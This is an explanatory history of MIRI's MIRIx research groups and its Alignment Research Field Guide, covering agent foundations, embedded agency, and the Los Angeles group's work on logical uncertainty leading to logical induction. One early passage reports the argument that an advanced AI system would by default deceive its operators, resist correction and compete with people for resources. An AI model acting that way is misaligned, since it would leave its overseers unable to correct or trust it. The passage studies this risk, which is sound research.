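# MIRI's Alignment Research Field Guide and the MIRIx research groups

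## MIRI, alignment theory and the start of MIRIx (2013 to 2014)

The *Alignment Research Field Guide* is a handbook for small groups who want to do theoretical research on AI alignment without a supervisor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published it in March 2019. MIRI originally wrote it for the groups in MIRIx, a programme that reimbursed people for the cost of running their own research workshops. The programme began in 2014, and MIRI lists it as discontinued as of 2024.

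AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Bird and Layzell (2002) reported a small example of the difficulty. They set a search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular repeating signal, and the program turned the tracks of the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. MIRI's first research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), used the case to warn that a system can pass its tests and still reach its goal by a route that nobody modelled. Soares and Fallenstein expected a system smarter than people to find many more such routes. They added that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so by default such a system would have reasons to compete with people for resources, deceive its operators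 and resist correction, even without a human-like desire for power.

Researchers still disagree about what "alignment" covers. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three uses: doing reliably what a user asks, not making harmful social trends worse, and not steering the world towards outcomes people would reject or, at the extreme, taking control from them. In 2013 and 2014 MIRI was concerned with the risk of takeover. Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. In 2013 MIRI called its subject "Friendly AI". Jha and colleagues say the phrase "AI alignment" came into use only around 2016.

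### From outreach to mathematics

MIRI began in 2000 and was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until early 2013. For its first four years it consisted of one person, Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to *2013 in Review*, MIRI put most of its effort from 2006 onwards into outreach, such as the annual Singularity Summit conference.

In April 2013 the institute announced in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* that it would do less outreach and put its research effort into mathematics. This was partly because the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge were now doing outreach, and MIRI did not think it could match the prestige of their universities.

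Choosing mathematics over other research needed more justification. MIRI classed an open question about Friendly AI as a maths problem if someone could already state it precisely, and otherwise as a philosophy problem, such as how to extrapolate human values. One of the maths problems, the Löbian obstacle, is that an agent that relies on proofs has trouble certifying a successor that reasons as it does, because by Martin Löb's theorem a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. MIRI hoped to turn philosophy problems into maths problems over time. It also expected mathematicians to work on a precisely stated problem whether or not they shared its worries about AI. Its evidence was that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog.

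MIRI's experience over the rest of the year was less encouraging than that anecdote suggests. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, wrote in the review of 2013 that the top researchers he approached most often complained that the work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to be worth the effort of understanding. The new workshops had introduced many people to the problems, but less independent work had followed than he had hoped.

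### Agent foundations

The mathematical programme became known as agent foundations. It studied how an ideal reasoner or decision-maker would work, as groundwork for alignment. Soares and Fallenstein explained its purpose with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, so a famous chess-playing automaton had to be a fraud. He reasoned that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, but no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves and backtracks from bad branches. Nobody could build the full tree, but his description let people say what a practical chess program was approximating and why it might work. MIRI wanted a similar description of ideal general intelligence.

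Soares and Fallenstein accepted that engineers often build things first and understand them later, but claimed that some of the theory has to come first where mistakes can cost lives. The case for agent foundations depends heavily on whether that is true of AI and whether agent foundations is the theory needed. MIRI wrote in 2018 that it expected solutions to agent foundations problems to clear up confusions about ideas such as "alignment", so that later developers could understand the problem properly, but not to tell anyone directly how to build a well-aligned system.

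The central confusion concerns agents that are part of the world they reason about and smaller than it, a topic MIRI later named embedded agency. The standard theory leaves such agents out. For example, its best-known ideal agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, starts with every computable world it might be in. It represents each world as a program q with weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so simpler worlds count for more. After each observation, it discards the programs that would have produced something different and picks the action with the highest expected total reward across the rest. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who is outside the game, can hold every possible version of it in mind, and never has to think about the player.

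If the agent is inside the game, it has to predict a world that includes itself. A complete model of that world would have to include the whole agent, even the memory that stores the model. The model would need to be as big as the agent and still have space for everything else.

A further problem is that AIXI is not computable, while every world on its list is. The list therefore omits any world that contains a second AIXI, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out. Evidence cannot add such a world, because Bayes' rule gives a hypothesis h, after evidence e, the probability P(h|e) = P(e|h)·P(h)/P(e), which stays at zero if P(h) was zero. AIXI would still predict nearly as well as any computable predictor, but Demski and Garrabrant note that the existing proofs that it acts well would not apply, because they assume that the true world is on the list.

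When an agent is part of the world it is predicting, its prediction can also make itself false. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of an unfinished road while the builders look at the map and deliberately build somewhere else, so no map can be accurate. Two agents that try to predict each other by running each other's programs never finish, because each simulation contains the other.

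Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, in *Reflective Oracles* (2015), found a partial solution that uses randomness. An oracle here is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs do, including programs that consult the oracle. A program could ask the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Either definite answer would be false. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, where the definition allows either answer. Agents with such an oracle can reason about one another without contradiction.

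They still need unlimited computing power, and unlike real reasoners, they know every consequence of what they believe. Someone can know all the rules of chess and have no idea whether White can force a win. Uncertainty about a statement whose truth logic already determines, but which nobody has worked out, is called logical uncertainty. It became the subject of the first MIRIx group. The wider puzzle remains a research topic. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the version of AIXI built on reflective oracles an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, largely because an algorithm can approximate it.

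### A field without a paradigm

People in alignment often describe their field as preparadigmatic, a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn meaning that researchers have not yet agreed on basic concepts, methods or standards of success. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), John Wentworth quotes Kuhn on optics before Newton, when every writer felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations and spent much of each book arguing with rival schools. Wentworth thought this fitted alignment well, because newcomers had to find their own agenda and explain at length why it made sense, and nobody knew what background they needed.

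In 2013 there was no textbook on agent foundations, but that March MIRI published a list of recommended courses in mathematics and related subjects. Soares taught himself from several of the textbooks on the list and attended a workshop before the end of the year. Supervisors were harder to find. At the end of 2013, only one of MIRI's five full-time staff, Yudkowsky, was a researcher. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (June 2014) described the institute as the only place that offered full-time jobs in Friendly AI research.

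It was also hard to tell whether research had achieved anything. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing whether the theorem helps with alignment, and Muehlhauser warned that people could work all day on something very close to the problem and produce nothing useful for solving it. For most of his review, he took "Friendly AI research" to mean whatever Yudkowsky thought it meant. That may have been a sensible working rule inside a tiny institute, but it was of little use to a group of students in another city.

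A related weakness persists in more empirical alignment research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on topics such as training from human feedback and safety testing, and found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. The study was a very small pilot with a single coder, and it did not cover agent foundations.

### The workshops and their limits

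Before MIRIx, people entered this research through MIRI's workshops. At the first, in November 2012, four people met for a week and produced the core of a paper on how a probabilistic logic can describe its own truths. MIRI held five more in 2013, with the smaller ones expected to cost about $5,000 each.

| Workshop in 2013 | Participants | Length | Main topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 12, of whom 5 stayed throughout | 3 weeks | As many open problems as possible |
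| July | 8 | 1 week | Reasoners that do not know every consequence of their beliefs; agents that reason about themselves |
| September | 11 | 1 week | Decision theory |
| November (Oxford) | 11 | 1 week | As in July |
| December | 13 | 1 week | As in July |

Thirty-five different researchers took part over the year. Fifteen had a PhD, nine of them in mathematics, and three were university faculty. Almost all were under 30. Abram Demski, who posted the field guide six years later, attended the July workshop and wrote up its main result.

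Between June and the end of the year, MIRI received 227 serious applications to attend its workshops. By the time of the review, it had judged 60 of them promising and had 47 still to process. Of the 60 promising applicants, 23 had attended a workshop. By mid-2014, MIRI had concluded that newcomers needed better tutorials and more time with the problems before they could contribute much to cutting-edge research. It planned to fill its research workshops mostly or entirely with veterans, so beginners needed somewhere else to learn. It held only one research workshop in 2014.

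### How MIRIx began

The idea came from Scott Garrabrant, later a MIRI researcher and Demski's co-author on *Embedded Agency*, who wanted to hold events like MIRI's workshops with a few friends in Los Angeles. One of the friends later recalled that they called these something like "mini MIRI workshops". MIRI asked them to stop using the name, because it implied that MIRI ran the events, and suggested "MIRIx" instead. The model was TEDx, a label that the TED conference organisation licenses for free to people who run their own local events. This story rests on that one recollection, but it fits the terms that MIRI later offered.

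MIRI announced the MIRIx programme on 29 May 2014 to fund mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers to organise their own Friendly AI workshops. Organisers could choose the format, whether friends meeting to read MIRI papers, work at a whiteboard, snack and go out to dinner, or several days of research on a particular problem. In some cases MIRI would send a research fellow to the first meeting to give tutorials and answer questions, or have one join over Skype. MIRI did not offer continuing supervision, or state in the announcement how much funding it would provide.

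On its page for the programme, MIRI gave three reasons for paying:

- to have more people exposed to AI safety problems and thinking about them;
- to find researchers to invite to its own workshops;
- to find researchers it would like to hire.

The page uses "AI safety" where the launch announcement used "Friendly AI", so MIRI probably revised the wording after 2014. But MIRI emphasized recruitment from the start. The June 2014 plan listed MIRIx under recruiting, and MIRI added that it would choose recruiting over building up the wider field where the two strongly conflicted.

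MIRI's stated goals for its own workshops in 2013 had been much the same, but they also included concrete progress on open problems, which its stated reasons for funding MIRIx did not. A MIRIx group could do original research, but those reasons would still apply if its members only read papers and one of them later applied for a job.

In its review of 2014, MIRI reported that it had grown from one full-time technical researcher to four, and that it had begun the year with "very few people available to do the work". MIRIx accounts for little of the increase. MIRI had recruited Fallenstein and Soares through its own workshops, and both joined in April 2014, the month before MIRIx launched. Patrick LaVictoire, who arrived in March 2015, had already worked on cooperation between programs at the April 2013 workshop. Any researchers MIRIx produced would have to come from the groups that formed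 after the announcement, or from the friends in Los Angeles who had started first.

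## The Los Angeles group and logical induction (2013 to 2016)

The Los Angeles group grew out of a chance acquaintance between Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. In 2013 Garrabrant, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was working alone on how to assign probabilities to logical statements. That December he described an idea to Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person at the local meetup for readers of the discussion site LessWrong. Demski had published a proposal for the same problem in 2012, and Garrabrant later thought that almost nobody else had been working on it. Demski told him that his idea was either wrong or equivalent to Demski's own. Garrabrant came to agree, and to think Demski's version was better.

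The two spent the next few months trying to prove things about Garrabrant's idea, and in April 2014 they invited others to join them. Demski had been to a MIRI workshop by then, but Garrabrant had never contacted the institute. The dates of private events in this account come from Garrabrant, partly from memory.

### Uncertainty about logic

They studied logical uncertainty, which more thinking can remove. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains it with a computer whose program you know but whose output you don't. If the output depends on a coin toss you didn't see, thinking won't tell you how the coin landed. But if the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, and you haven't done the calculation, you could find the answer without observing the world.

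Standard probability theory handles uncertainty about the coin better than uncertainty about the digit. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is in fact a 7. That follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so in logic "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and anyone who obeys the rule has to be as sure of the digit as they are that 1 + 1 = 2, even if nobody has calculated it yet. I. J. Good recognised the problem as early as 1950.

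Garrabrant first proposed a procedure that looked for a set of sentences whose probabilities should add up to 1, such as a statement and its negation, and adjusted the probabilities whenever they did not. He conjectured that repeating these adjustments forever would converge on one particular distribution. His post *Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score* probably describes the same distribution. A forecaster's Bayes score is higher when they gave more probability to what turned out to be true. The post proposes choosing probabilities that score as well as possible even if an adversary decides which of the consistent possibilities is real.

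He and Demski gave the proposal up because of how it handled implications. Suppose you learn that A implies B. That is the same as learning "not-A or B", and ordinary conditioning gives

P(B | A implies B) = P(B) / P(not-A or B).

The denominator is at most 1, so the result is never below P(B). If A and B are independent and each has probability 0.5, then "not-A or B" has probability 0.75, and B rises from 0.5 to 0.67 while A falls to 0.33. People reason this way too. A mathematician who shows that a conjecture follows from some other plausible statement has, if anything, a new reason to believe the conjecture. Under Garrabrant's proposal, however, learning that A implies B could sharply lower the probability of B.

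### The first meetings

On 20 April, Garrabrant (2014) announced the first meeting in *Southern California FAI Workshop* ("FAI" stood for Friendly AI). Nine people met the following Saturday at an institute of the University of Southern California (USC). They worked from ten until five with few digressions, and MIRI paid for dinner. According to one participant, they covered three topics: a way round Löb's theorem, Demski's proposal, and what to do with probabilities that contradict one another. The hosts then continued working on the last topic for another seven hours.

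*Summary of the first SoCal FAI Workshop* describes the geometrical idea that excited them and how it failed. You can treat an assignment of probabilities to sentences as a point in space, with one coordinate per sentence. The coherent assignments, which respect every logical relation between the sentences, lie on a flat surface. You might then repair an incoherent assignment by moving it to the nearest point on that surface. Garrabrant hoped to start from the point that gives every sentence probability ½ and see what resulted.

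Garrabrant spent most of the next day writing this up before he found the flaw. It appears with three sentences of which exactly one is true, where coherent probabilities satisfy x + y + z = 1. The nearest point on that plane to (1, 1, 0) is (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), and −⅓ is not a probability. A reader suggested moving instead to the nearest point on the plane whose coordinates are all valid probabilities. Garrabrant replied that the real space has infinitely many dimensions, and that he needed to get there through a series of small local corrections. He did not see how to do that under the reader's restriction.

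He still called the day a success. It had introduced several mathematically minded people to the problems, and they set up an email list and decided to meet monthly. The participant who counted the topics admitted to knowing little mathematics and found the intensity "a little bit frightening". But that participant left excited about the subject and hoped to read some of the papers before the next meeting.

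By June the group was called MIRIxLosAngeles. The announcement of its next session, *Second MIRIxLosAngeles meeting*, said that newcomers would not need experience in AI but would probably need some in mathematics, and that anyone who could follow MIRI's papers should be fine. To respect MIRI's guidelines on doing research that lowers existential risk instead of raising it, the organisers ruled out work on making an approximate reasoner fast enough for practical use.

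### The Benford test

In August 2014 Garrabrant and Demski visited MIRI to talk about logical uncertainty with Nate Soares, Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. They presented the repair procedure, although they had already abandoned it. The conversation also covered the idea that a sufficiently late digit of π should get probability 1/10 of being 0. Soon afterwards Garrabrant gave the Los Angeles group the new project of finding a general algorithm for assigning probabilities like this.

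Defining "this sort of thing" takes some care, because a single question doesn't test how well a program guesses. Any program that searches through all possible proofs will eventually settle each digit of π and give it probability 0 or 1. MIRI's *New paper*, a 2015 post announcing the group's results, quotes Garrabrant's solution, which is to ask the program harder and harder questions as it gets more time to think, and see whether its guesses approach the right value along the whole sequence.

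For a concrete sequence, he used Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many naturally occurring collections of numbers. The digit d comes first with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 0.301 for 1, 0.176 for 2 and 0.046 for 9. Powers of 3 provably follow the law. Of the first twenty, 3¹ to 3²⁰, six (30 per cent) begin with a 1: 3⁹, 3¹¹, 3¹³, 3¹⁵, 3¹⁷ and 3¹⁹.

The questions get harder through repeated exponentiation. One arrow means an ordinary power, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows stack the powers, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of that many threes. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) think that probably no one will ever know its first digit. But it is a power of 3, so a sensible quick estimate of the probability that it starts with a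 1 is 0.301. An algorithm passes the Benford test if, with limited time for each sentence, the probability it gives to "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1", where n is the number of arrows, tends to log₁₀(2) as n grows.

A programmer could cheat by writing 0.30103 into the code. Garrabrant wanted an algorithm that finds the number without being given it and works equally well on any other sequence of the same kind. He therefore had to define that kind of sequence, and the definition is the paper's main conceptual contribution.

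### What looks random to a fast program

A frequency of 30.1 per cent does not by itself make 0.301 the best guess. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a 2015 forum version of the test, the sequence was the Ackermann numbers, where the nth is n, then n arrows, then n again. If n is 10 or 100 or any other power of 10, the nth Ackermann number is a power of 10 as well, and must begin with a 1. A fast program can pick out those cases. A reasoner that gave them 0.301 like the rest would be missing an easy pattern, and the right answer for them is 1. (The published version avoids the complication by using only threes.)

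So a sequence of sentences looks random, with probability p, if no fast program can select a part of it where the share of true sentences settles anywhere other than p. Garrabrant and colleagues make this exact. Let W be any fast program that selects sentences from the sequence, let K(W) be its length in bits, and let r be the share of true sentences among the first m that it selects. The sequence is an "irreducible pattern" with probability p if there is a constant c such that, for every such W and every m from 3 upwards,

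|r − p| < c · K(W) · √(log log m) / √m.

The right-hand side is how much deviation the definition allows for chance. It comes from a theorem about how far a run of coin tosses strays from its average, so a random sequence would stay within it. Without c and K(W), it is about 0.015 for 10,000 sentences and 0.0016 for a million. The limit is looser for longer programs, because anyone who tries enough complicated selection rules will find one that picks out a lucky streak by chance.

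Nobody has proved that the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 behave like this. Garrabrant and colleagues assume it, and add that any fast-growing sequence that follows Benford's law would also work. Their theorem covers the general version of the test, in which an algorithm must find the right p for every irreducible pattern.

### The algorithm of 2015

For about six months, everything the group tried failed the test. In March 2015 Garrabrant found an algorithm that passed, though he thought it was hacky and ugly.

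In outline it works as an actuary does, by finding a class of similar cases and using their record. To give a probability to sentence number N, it tries each of the candidates 0/N, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. One short program, X, proposes a reference class that includes the sentence. Another, Y, picks out a subgroup in which the frequency might be different. The algorithm takes the sentences that belong to both and that a proof search has already settled. If there are Q of them and a share F is true, then the candidate P gets the penalty

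|F − P| · √Q / (K(Y) · √(log log Q)).

If X is longer in bits than this number, its length becomes the penalty instead, which discourages contrived reference classes. For every challenge Y, the algorithm looks for the X that answers it with the lowest penalty. It then scores each candidate by the highest of these penalties and outputs the candidate with the lowest score.

If 30.1 per cent of the settled sentences are true, the candidate 0.5 is wrong by 0.199. Its penalty, before dividing by the length of Y, is about 4.5 after 1,000 settled sentences and about 123 after a million, and it keeps growing forever. The penalty for the right answer stays below a fixed limit, so the right answer eventually wins. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge.

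Six people wrote the 2015 version of the paper: Garrabrant, Siddharth Bhaskar, Demski, Joanna Garrabrant, George Koleszarik and Evan Lloyd. The group had begun with nine people the year before. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen joined the six for the version that went to a conference on artificial general intelligence in July 2016. In that version, Bhaskar and Lloyd gave UCLA as their affiliation, Garrabrant gave UCLA and MIRI, Demski gave USC and MIRI, and Benson-Tilsen gave MIRI and the University of California, Berkeley. Joanna Garrabrant and Koleszarik listed none.

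At a later session, the group devised a method in which randomly chosen programs compete to be king. The method uses the king's predictions until a challenger does much better on the sentences that both have predicted and that a proof search has settled. The nth program in the queue takes over if the product of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers is at least n times the king's. If the king gave 0.5 to each of ten correct answers and the challenger gave 0.8, the ratio is about 110, so a challenger would win from any of the first 109 places. The method passed a version of the Benford test but was hardly better than the algorithm the group already had. Garrabrant stopped working on it but wrote it up in case someone else could use it.

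The chore of writing up the first algorithm led Garrabrant to MIRI. He planned to ask Luke Muehlhauser for a summer job turning it into a paper, but became a contractor instead. He attended his first MIRI workshop in May 2015 and joined the staff full time in December. MIRI funded MIRIx for recruiting, so on its own terms the group had already justified the spending on its dinners. But Garrabrant and Demski had started the group before the programme existed, and Garrabrant might have come to Berkeley without it.

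### Two goals that would not fit together

The Benford algorithm assigned each sentence a probability based on its reference class, but did nothing to keep the probabilities of related sentences consistent. In 2015, Garrabrant noticed that even its probability for a single sentence might not converge over time.

Demski's 2012 proposal had the opposite strengths. It builds a complete theory by drawing sentences at random, favoring simple ones, and keeping each one that does not contradict those already kept. A sentence's probability is the chance that it ends up in the theory. A program can compute estimates that converge to these probabilities, which are coherent: theorems have probability 1, contradictions have probability 0, and if two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. An algorithm whose estimates converge to coherent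 probabilities has limit coherence.

Limit coherence alone guarantees very little about the probabilities a program currently assigns. A program could give every unproved sentence probability 0, change it to 1 when a proof turns up, and eventually be right about every theorem without ever making a useful guess. Demski's proposal is much better than that, but it is also bad at learning from frequencies. *Results from MIRI's December Workshop* describes a case from 2013 in which the evidence suggests that some property holds for 90 per cent of the numbers in an enormous range. The sensible probability that an arbitrary number in the range has the property is 0.9, but Demski's proposal gives about 0.5.

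The two abilities are compatible, since limit coherence concerns the probability of one sentence as the days go by and the Benford test concerns a new sentence each day, but the natural way to get either one ruled out the other. At MIRI's first summer fellows programme in July 2015, Garrabrant defined an intermediate goal called inductive coherence, which strengthened limit coherence to get good behaviour sooner, and Fallenstein found a modification of Demski's proposal that met it. That November, Garrabrant had a cleaner way of passing the Benford test, in which many hypotheses make predictions and each can abstain on days when it has none to make. In January 2016 he could pass a harder version of the test, but he still had a separate algorithm for each ability.

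### A market that nobody can milk

In February 2016, while walking to work, Garrabrant saw that both goals were special cases of a single requirement. If the probabilities are treated as betting odds, no one with a limited stake should be able to win an unlimited amount, even if they see the odds every day and bet only when they like. One kind of gambler can win an unlimited amount if the odds fail the Benford test, and another kind can if the odds lack limit coherence. Garrabrant told people at the MIRI office, and the same day he and Jessica Taylor proved that odds meeting the requirement exist. The next six months went mostly into tidying the theory.

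The finished version replaces the gambler with a trader. Each logical sentence is a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner must buy and sell that share at a price equal to its probability for the sentence. A slow process publishes a few more theorems each day. A trader is a rule for placing orders that a computer can work out in polynomial time, so the time needed on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Each day, you value the trader's holdings in every way that the theorems published so far leave open. The trader exploits the market if those values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no such trader exploits.

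A logical inductor cannot leave the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. If it did, a trader could buy one share a day, risking 50 cents a day until the proof appears and making 50 cents every day after that.

The same reasoning shows why a logical inductor passes the Benford test. Suppose 30.1 per cent of the sentences about first digits are true, with no pattern that a fast program can find, and the reasoner prices each at 0.20. A trader who buys one share in each of 1,000 sentences pays 200 and collects about 301, gaining about 101. Chance is unlikely to erase this gain, because if the truth values behave like independent random draws, the number of winning shares typically varies by only 14 or 15, and the trader loses money only if fewer than 200 win. At a price of 0.40, the trader sells the shares instead, taking in 400 and paying out about 301. The trader has to limit how much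 it has at stake while it waits for earlier sentences to be settled, but it has unlimited time to trade. The profit disappears only if the price approaches 0.301.

Coherence follows from a different trade. Suppose the published theorems show that A and B cannot both be true, and the prices are 0.30 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.50 for "A or B". A trader buys one share of "A or B" for 50 cents and sells one share each of A and B for a total of 60 cents. The payouts cancel whether A, B or neither is true, so the trader keeps 10 cents. Similarly, if a price swings between 0.40 and 0.60 forever, a trader who buys low and sells high makes 20 cents on every swing, so prices have to settle.

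A difficulty remained with sentences about the market itself. One example is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, which everyone should buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or above. Taylor contributed the requirement that a trader's orders change continuously as prices change, an idea similar to the one that makes reflective oracles work. A trader who buys at one price and sells at a higher one must then do neither at some price in between. This also gives a way to build a logical inductor, by merging a growing list of traders into one giant trader and each day posting prices at which it would not trade.

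### How much the theory achieves

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that people had wanted in a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have only two, that a computer can run it and that no efficient trader can exploit it, and proved that ten more follow. Their main argument for the criterion is that so few requirements imply so many others. The criterion is similar to the one in a classic argument for ordinary probability theory, which holds that anyone who breaks the rules will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. That argument assumes a bookmaker who knows every logical fact, while the new criterion limits the bookmaker to what a computer can work out in reasonable time.

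A logical inductor can therefore assign a high probability to a statement before it has been proved. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Running the program proves it for each input separately, but takes longer and longer. After enough cases, a logical inductor learns the pattern and gives the nth case a probability near 1 by day n, however long the calculation would take. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

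A large weakness is that the theory puts no useful limit on how many cases are "enough". The algorithm also wastes computing power and has no way to choose which questions are worth spending it on. Its confidence in a general law does not approach certainty as confirming examples accumulate, a property that earlier work had shown to be incompatible with others on the list. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account" of logical uncertainty. In 2017 the same five people published a shorter statement of the criterion, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*.

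All five were at MIRI: Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Taylor. The Los Angeles group therefore contributed to logical induction but did not produce it. The group posed the Benford test, tried and rejected several approaches, and wrote the first paper with a solution. It also gave Garrabrant people to work on the problem with regularly for a year. The attempt to combine the test with limit coherence came after MIRI hired him, and he drew on Fallenstein's and Taylor's work. The group's success also owed something to luck, because one person at Garrabrant's meetup, Demski, had already published an answer to his question.

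### The reviewers' verdict

Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, was deciding in 2016 how much to give MIRI and reviewed five recent results that MIRI considered among its best. Four technical advisers and eight academics took part. Two of the results were Garrabrant's papers leading up to logical induction, one on inductive coherence, with Demski among the co-authors, and one on learning from feedback that arrives after long delays. A third was logical induction itself, which MIRI had not yet written up and asked to keep confidential, so only two of Open Philanthropy's own advisers assessed it.

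The advisers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy summarized their impression by comparing the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have got much further in that time. They also doubted that the research mattered much for safety, especially if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. AI has since developed largely through deep learning. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years.

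Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, conceded much of this. He agreed that the results in Garrabrant's two papers were easy to get once you were looking for them, and said that the proof in one had taken less than a week. He had told Open Philanthropy beforehand that there was an 8 per cent chance of outside reviewers calling that paper good. He thought the achievement was the earlier insight that a reasoner needs to track both logical relations and frequencies, and that the obvious ways of doing each rule out the other. The reviewers had mostly judged how hard it was to get from that insight to a theorem.

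Logical induction supports his view to some extent, since it resolved the conflict between the two papers. A critic replied that MIRI should have sent its strongest papers by academic standards. He added that if a sympathetic reviewer could spend a hundred hours on the agenda and remain unconvinced, the more likely explanation was that the research was not very good. He bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI's research would not be more favourable.

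He lost, and the money went to MIRI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, earlier than it had planned. A major reason, quoted in MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers considered outstanding. This was one reviewer's opinion, and it did more to resolve doubts about the work's technical quality than about whether it makes AI safer.

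### Logical induction in 2026

Recent assessments are scarce. Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026), a survey meant to draw mathematicians into the field, presents logical induction as one answer to a problem about programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots do cooperate, which follows from Löb's theorem. But an agent facing an unfamiliar program may have to act before any proof is available. It can still have a definite degree of confidence that its opponent will cooperate if it treats that claim as a share and keeps a price for it, as a logical inductor would. Levine's open problem in this area is about how long FairBot's proofs have to be and does not involve logical induction.

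## The other MIRIx groups before the guide (2014 to 2018)

By March 2015, ten months after launching the programme, MIRI counted 14 active MIRIx groups around the world and about 85 people who had attended at least one workshop. MIRI sponsored 36 MIRIx events in 2015 and said it sponsored "dozens" in 2016.

If there were still about 14 groups in 2015, 36 events works out to two or three per group that year. The Los Angeles group had planned to meet every month, so the others either met less often or did not ask MIRI to pay for every meeting. MIRI published these counts without the cost of the events. It is less clear how active the groups were in 2017 and 2018.

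### A session in Waterloo

Sam Eisenstat's *MIRIxUW workshop report* (2015) is one of the best first-hand accounts of an ordinary session. It describes how four people from MIRIxUW, a group at the University of Waterloo in Canada, met on 7 February 2015. Eisenstat, who organised the session, had chosen three works on logical uncertainty, by Benya Fallenstein, Paul Christiano and Abram Demski. The group spent most of its time reading through Christiano's paper and discussing whatever seemed interesting or confusing.

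One thing they worked out was why Christiano's rule for updating beliefs uses a Bregman divergence, a general way of measuring how far one point p is from another point q. You choose a convex (bowl-shaped) function F and calculate

D(p, q) = F(p) − F(q) − ∇F(q) · (p − q),

which is the gap between F at p and a straight-line forecast of it made from q. If F is the sum of the squared coordinates, D is the ordinary squared distance. That was the measure behind the failed repair in Los Angeles, which turned the inconsistent probabilities (1, 1, 0) into (⅔, ⅔, −⅓). If F is instead the sum of x log x over the coordinates, the nearest point whose coordinates add up to 1 is (½, ½, 0), and all three numbers are valid probabilities.

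Most of the other results were questions to follow up. One participant noticed that a definition of Christiano's resembled quantum logic, and persuaded Eisenstat that type theory, a formal language for both programs and proofs, might help with logical uncertainty. Eisenstat explained why some starting probabilities related to the ones Fallenstein had proposed were "dogmatic", and conjectured that Fallenstein's were too.

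Eisenstat also listed the prerequisites for this material: first-order logic, computability theory, two kinds of information theory and semidefinite programming. He thought logic mattered most and offered to give lectures. He also passed on Nate Soares's recommendation of a textbook, but hadn't read enough of it to recommend it himself. So even a group that could follow MIRI's papers had to do some of its own teaching. The Waterloo group isn't on MIRI's last published list of groups, which dates from after the guide, so it had probably stopped meeting by then.

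### From a group to MIRI

MIRI wanted to recruit researchers from the groups. Its technical programme had grown more slowly in 2014 than Luke Muehlhauser had hoped, mostly because too few staff were available to start new recruitment projects. MIRI therefore contracted a MIRIx participant, James Cook, to look after and expand the programme. Eisenstat copied the Waterloo report to Cook, so MIRI probably heard something about how individual sessions went.

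MIRI was inviting promising MIRIx participants to its workshops in the summer of 2015 and had begun paying particularly productive ones to work remotely and part time on its research problems.

The attendance lists in MIRI's *Research Workshops* suggest that some group members took up the invitations. Nine people attended the first introductory workshop, held in May 2015, and four of them were MIRI staff. Of the other five, Scott Garrabrant and Evan Lloyd came from the Los Angeles group and Eisenstat from Waterloo. Demski and Siddharth Bhaskar, also from Los Angeles, attended another workshop in June.

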